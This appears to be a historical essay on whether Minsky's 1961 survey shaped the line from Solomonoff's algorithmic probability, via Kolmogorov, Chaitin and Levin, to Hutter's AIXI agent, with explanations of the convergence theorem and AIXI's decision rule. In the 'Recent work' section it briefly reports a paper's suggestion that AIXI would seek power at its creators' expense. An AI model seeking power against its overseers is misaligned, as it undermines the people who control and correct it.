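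However, the scheme was the one from 1956, as Minsky made plain in a 2011 round-table discussion that Grace Solomonoff quotes at length. He recalled being very impressed by the Dartmouth paper with its "little N-grams". He thought neural networks had offered only a simple statistical kind of learning, while Solomonoff considered what different arrangements of symbols might mean. So Minsky admired the early work partly because it was unlike statistics, and he regretted that AI had gone back to statistical learning since the 1980s. He granted that the later theory was beautiful and solved many philosophical problems, but said "I'm not sure that it's a good line to pursue" and proposed republishing the old paper.

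Minsky's 2010 recollection calls for some caution, because he wrote it more than fifty years after the event, in memory of a close friend. He had also given a somewhat different account to Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI. He told her that he had taken Newell and Simon's theorem-proving program so calmly because he had already sketched a machine for proving theorems in geometry and simulated it by hand in an hour or so. This need not contradict the later story, since his talks with Solomonoff could have influenced the geometry machine. But the earlier account means that he had a symbolic project of his own that summer, and that he could describe his change of mind without mentioning Solomonoff.

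Much of the record also comes from Solomonoff's widow. Her most dependable account is her article on Dartmouth, which draws on letters and notes from the time. Her memoirs are less reliable. The 2026 version names the Ford Foundation as the workshop's sponsor, although the letters she cites in the Dartmouth article are from the Rockefeller Foundation. She quotes Minsky's tribute in nearly the same words in the 2026 memoir and in *Events Foreseen; Ray Solmonoff and his Theory of Probabilistic Prediction* (2020), so this error does not cast doubt on the quotation. Her change of mind over whether the 1956 paper was probabilistic matters more. A reader of the 2026 memoir could easily think that Minsky had been won over to probabilistic prediction, but his remarks in 2011 suggest that he had not.

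Minsky sounded much keener at the end of his life. In an interview that Mind Matters published as *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?* (2021), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin recalled sharing a panel with him in New York about a year before Minsky's death in 2016. Minsky said that the decisive step forward since Gödel was to use this approach to make predictions, and that people should look for good approximations because the exact calculation was impossible. The remark surprised Chaitin, who had been working on closely related mathematics since the 1960s, which suggests that Minsky had not been promoting the theory ever since the survey.

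## From algorithmic probability to AIXI

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) turned Solomonoff's method of prediction into a theory of action, forty years after the Preliminary Report. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, weights possible environments much as Solomonoff weighted programs, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Several people had reshaped Solomonoff's theory in between. If Minsky's survey influenced AIXI, it must have been through one of them or through Hutter himself.

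### Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Levin

According to Gács and Vitányi, Kolmogorov began lecturing on the complexity of descriptions in Moscow at about the time of Minsky's symposium paper of April 1961. In 1965 he published his definition of what is now called Kolmogorov complexity, together with the invariance theorem. He later wrote that he reached these conclusions in 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. From 1968 on, he credited Solomonoff with an independent discovery. Gács and Vitányi do not say how he learned of Solomonoff's work. The most likely source is Solomonoff's 1964 journal papers, though he may have learned of it from Minsky's survey.

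Solomonoff wondered why Kolmogorov, who wanted to define information and randomness, had not applied the same ideas to induction. *Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* gives Levin's explanation that induction was not yet a "mathematical" problem, because there may have been no good definition of it and no general test of how well an inductive system worked. Minsky had made a similar point in the survey when he asked for a criterion of success.

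Gregory Chaitin found the definition independently as a student in New York, and Gács and Vitányi credit him with formulating it properly at the end of a 1969 paper. In his interview with Mind Matters, he said he had been reading Shannon, Turing and John von Neumann's work on game theory. A footnote in von Neumann about whether the theory needs a world with randomness reminded him of an essay he had written to get into a Columbia University programme for school pupils. In it he had defined a random sequence as one without structure. He began working out the mathematics in the summer after his first year at City College. He doesn't name Solomonoff or Minsky among his starting points.

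Levin learned of Solomonoff from Kolmogorov. He added a reference to Solomonoff's work but found its informal style hard to digest. Gács and Vitányi say that Levin arrived at M, the modern form of algorithmic probability, as a natural framework for studying complexity and randomness, not in response to Solomonoff.

Levin's main addition was a theorem that M dominates every computable probability distribution. If the shortest program that computes a distribution μ is K(μ) bits long, then M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every sequence x, up to a constant factor that depends only on the machine. For example, if μ has a 10-bit program, M never gives a sequence much less than a thousandth of the probability that μ gives it. The theorem also covers semimeasures that can only be approximated from below. A weighted average of all of these therefore agrees with M up to a constant factor,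 and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* notes that researchers commonly substitute M for the average.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff's 1978 paper used dominance to prove that his method works. Suppose that a computable source μ produces an endless sequence of bits. Before each bit, compare the probability of a 0 according to M with its true probability according to μ, and square the difference. Let S_n be the expected value of this square at the nth bit, averaged over the sequences that μ might have produced so far. Hutter, Legg and Vitányi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, state the result as

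S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + … ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2.

The sum is finite even though it runs over infinitely many predictions. If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the total is at most 34.7. A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01, so the expected number of such misses is below 3,500, however long the sequence runs.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) × ln 2, leaving aside the machine's constant. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared error, so dividing by two gives the bound.

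Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The probability M assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1 for the digits of π and 1/2 for the random bits. Solomonoff's method thus learns which parts of the data have a pattern.

The theorem also nearly answers Minsky's question about the choice of computer. If describing the source takes 10 more bits on a second universal machine, the bound rises by only about 3.5. Both machines' predictions converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. Unlike the invariance theorem, this result is about predictions, but it appeared 17 years after the survey.

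The bound holds only for computable sources, and because M itself is not computable, no actual machine can make these predictions. Gács and Vitányi accept the criticism that the formula belongs to a different category from the sources it predicts.

### Back to an AI audience

Levin arrived in Boston in 1978 and became Solomonoff's friend. Levin's influence is plain in Solomonoff's paper for the 1985 workshop on uncertainty, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. Solomonoff had addressed AI researchers at their international conference in Tbilisi ten years earlier, but now he could offer a search method as well as a theory of prediction.

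The method applies to problems whose proposed solutions can be checked, such as proving a theorem. It tests candidates roughly in order of t/p, where t is the time a test takes and p is the probability that the candidate is right. A candidate with a probability of 1/10 that takes one second to test (t/p = 10) comes before one with a probability of 1/2 that takes 100 seconds (t/p = 200). Solomonoff argued that this search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible one, provided that the probabilities already contain everything known about the problem. He warned that a superficial reader might take this for a claim to have solved most of AI. The hard part was putting the knowledge into the probabilities, which he thought possible even for the kind of knowledge in frame theory, Minsky's account of how people use stored expectations about familiar situations.

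Meanwhile, Ming Li and Vitányi were bringing the Russian and American work together. In *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (1992), they argued that Solomonoff's method is fundamental and that many other principles of induction are computable approximations to it. Their textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, reached its second edition in 1997, and Hutter referred his readers to it for further literature.

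### How AIXI works

In Hutter's model, an agent and its environment take turns. Each turn, the agent chooses an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. If the agent knew the probabilities of the environment's responses, it could choose its actions using ordinary decision theory, and Hutter says there is "nothing remarkable or new" in that part. His new step was to replace the unknown probabilities with Solomonoff's, after changing the programs so that they take the agent's actions as input.

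In cycle k, AIXI chooses the action

a_k = arg max_(a_k) Σ_(o_k r_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−|q|),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. U is a universal machine, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The sum over q adds the weights of the programs that would turn a given series of actions into a given series of observations and rewards. It leaves out programs that contradict the agent's past, as in prediction. The square brackets contain the reward still to come in that possible future. To their left, each Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each max represents the agent choosing the best action at a later cycle. "Arg max" gives the action with the highest value.

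Suppose three programs fit the agent's past, with the same weights as on the toy machine described earlier: 4/32 for a 3-bit program and 1/32 for each of two 5-bit programs. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 in all three programs. Going right gives 0 in the short program and 2 in the long ones, so the probability of getting 2 is 1/3. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 1 for left and 2/3 for right, so AIXI goes left.

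With ten cycles remaining, always going left earns 10. Going right once would reveal which kind of program is true. AIXI would then have a 2/3 chance of earning nothing in that cycle and 9 afterwards, and a 1/3 chance of earning 20 in all. The average is about 12.7, so AIXI goes right to find out, even though it will probably earn less than 10. A pure predictor never faces this choice because its forecasts do not affect the data it sees.

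This freedom also makes the choice of machine matter more. On a machine where each of the two long programs needs ten extra bits, the probability that going right is rewarded falls to about 1 in 2,000. AIXI would then go left in all ten cycles. The rewards for going left fit all three programs, so AIXI would never get the evidence it needs to correct the mistake. In prediction, by contrast, enough data makes up for a poor choice of machine.

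Hutter called proving general guarantees about AIXI's rewards the main theoretical challenge, and there is still no guarantee for AIXI as strong as Solomonoff's 1978 theorem. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not show that AIXI is better than any other agent.

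Nobody can compute AIXI exactly. Its sum over programs is incomputable for the same reason as M, and the agent also has to compare the values of different actions. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses at the best action would eventually stop changing. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI itself is not limit-computable, but that a version that may fall slightly short of the highest expected reward is.

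Hutter also proposed a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each one t steps per cycle. It needs about t × 2^l steps in each cycle, so each extra bit of program length doubles the number of steps. Hutter thought he had reduced AI to a computational problem, but conceded that he might only have moved the difficulty to another level.

### Recent work on AIXI

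Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, established the subject, which is still active. Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones. AIXI scores highest partly by definition, since it maximises the same average.

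Other researchers are changing the AIXI agent itself. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) predicts the total reward that will follow an action without first modelling the environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, and suggests that the original agent would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version for agents that are part of the world they predict, whereas AIXI is separate from its environment.

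### Whether the line passes through Minsky

Hutter's first AIXI paper lists 44 references, none of them to Minsky. Five are to Solomonoff, from the 1964 papers to one from 1999, two are to Levin, and four are to Li and Vitányi. The Solomonoff references include the workshop paper that marked his return to an AI audience, so Hutter knew of that paper. Hutter also cites his own earlier paper on error bounds for Solomonoff's predictions, which suggests that he came to AIXI through the convergence theorem.

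Minsky's absence from Hutter's list is only weak evidence that the survey had no influence on AIXI. Hutter also left out the Preliminary Report, and AIXI certainly descends from that. Authors usually cite the fullest statement of a result, and after 1964 nobody needed to cite Minsky's five sentences for it. The list shows that Hutter could build AIXI without the survey, but he may still have read it. A citation wouldn't have proved much either, since a paper on AI could cite a famous survey for many reasons.

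None of the people who developed the theory is known to have started from Minsky's passage, so the case for a continuous line from the survey to AIXI rests on timing and resemblance. The survey described the theory in print three years before Solomonoff's journal papers. It also moved directly from prediction to a creature that acts on its environment, which looks like a rough sketch of AIXI to a reader who knows it, but Minsky did not connect the two subjects.

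There is evidence for nearly every step from algorithmic probability to AIXI through Solomonoff's own papers and the Moscow school. Kolmogorov told Levin about Solomonoff, Solomonoff used Levin's dominance theorem in 1978, and Hutter cited both men. Recent papers also cite Solomonoff directly. *From AGI to ASI* cites his 1964 work for the prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites his 1978 paper for Solomonoff induction. The one gap is how Kolmogorov first heard of Solomonoff, which could conceivably have been through Minsky's survey.

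Minsky made his best-supported contribution to the ideas behind AIXI in conversation, several years before he wrote the survey. Grace Solomonoff writes that he and McCarthy introduced her husband to Turing machines in the years before Dartmouth. Ray Solomonoff's later theory depends on these machines, and he called the translation of logic into statements about them "a real revelation".

### Minsky's late praise

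Hutter's web page *Algorithmic Information Theory* quotes Minsky as calling algorithmic probability "the most important discovery since Gödel" and urging everyone to spend the rest of their lives working on it. This is the panel remark that surprised Chaitin. It appears in the recording of the World Science Festival's *The Limits of Understanding*, where the biologist Paul Nurse moderated a discussion among Minsky, Chaitin, the novelist Rebecca Goldstein and the astrophysicist Mario Livio.

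Chaitin remembered the panel as taking place about a year before Minsky's death in January 2016, but Hutter's page dates the remark to 2010. The earlier date is more likely, because Discover's *World Science Festival*, a report on the same discussion, quotes Chaitin as saying "Eighty years later" about Gödel's theorem of 1931. Eighty is a more natural rounding of the 79 years to 2010 than of the 84 years to the date Chaitin remembered.

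If Minsky praised the theory in 2010, his doubts at the 2011 round table about whether it was "a good line to pursue" came later, so he did not simply grow keener on it in his last years. The occasion may also have encouraged him to be generous, since Solomonoff had died the previous December and Chaitin, whom Minsky credited with the discovery alongside Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, was on the stage with him.

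Minsky's remark in 2010 cannot show what readers of his survey noticed in 1961. By 2010 the theory included the work of Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Levin and a proof that its predictions converge, none of which was part of the theory he described in the survey. The remark also came ten years too late to influence Hutter's first paper on AIXI.
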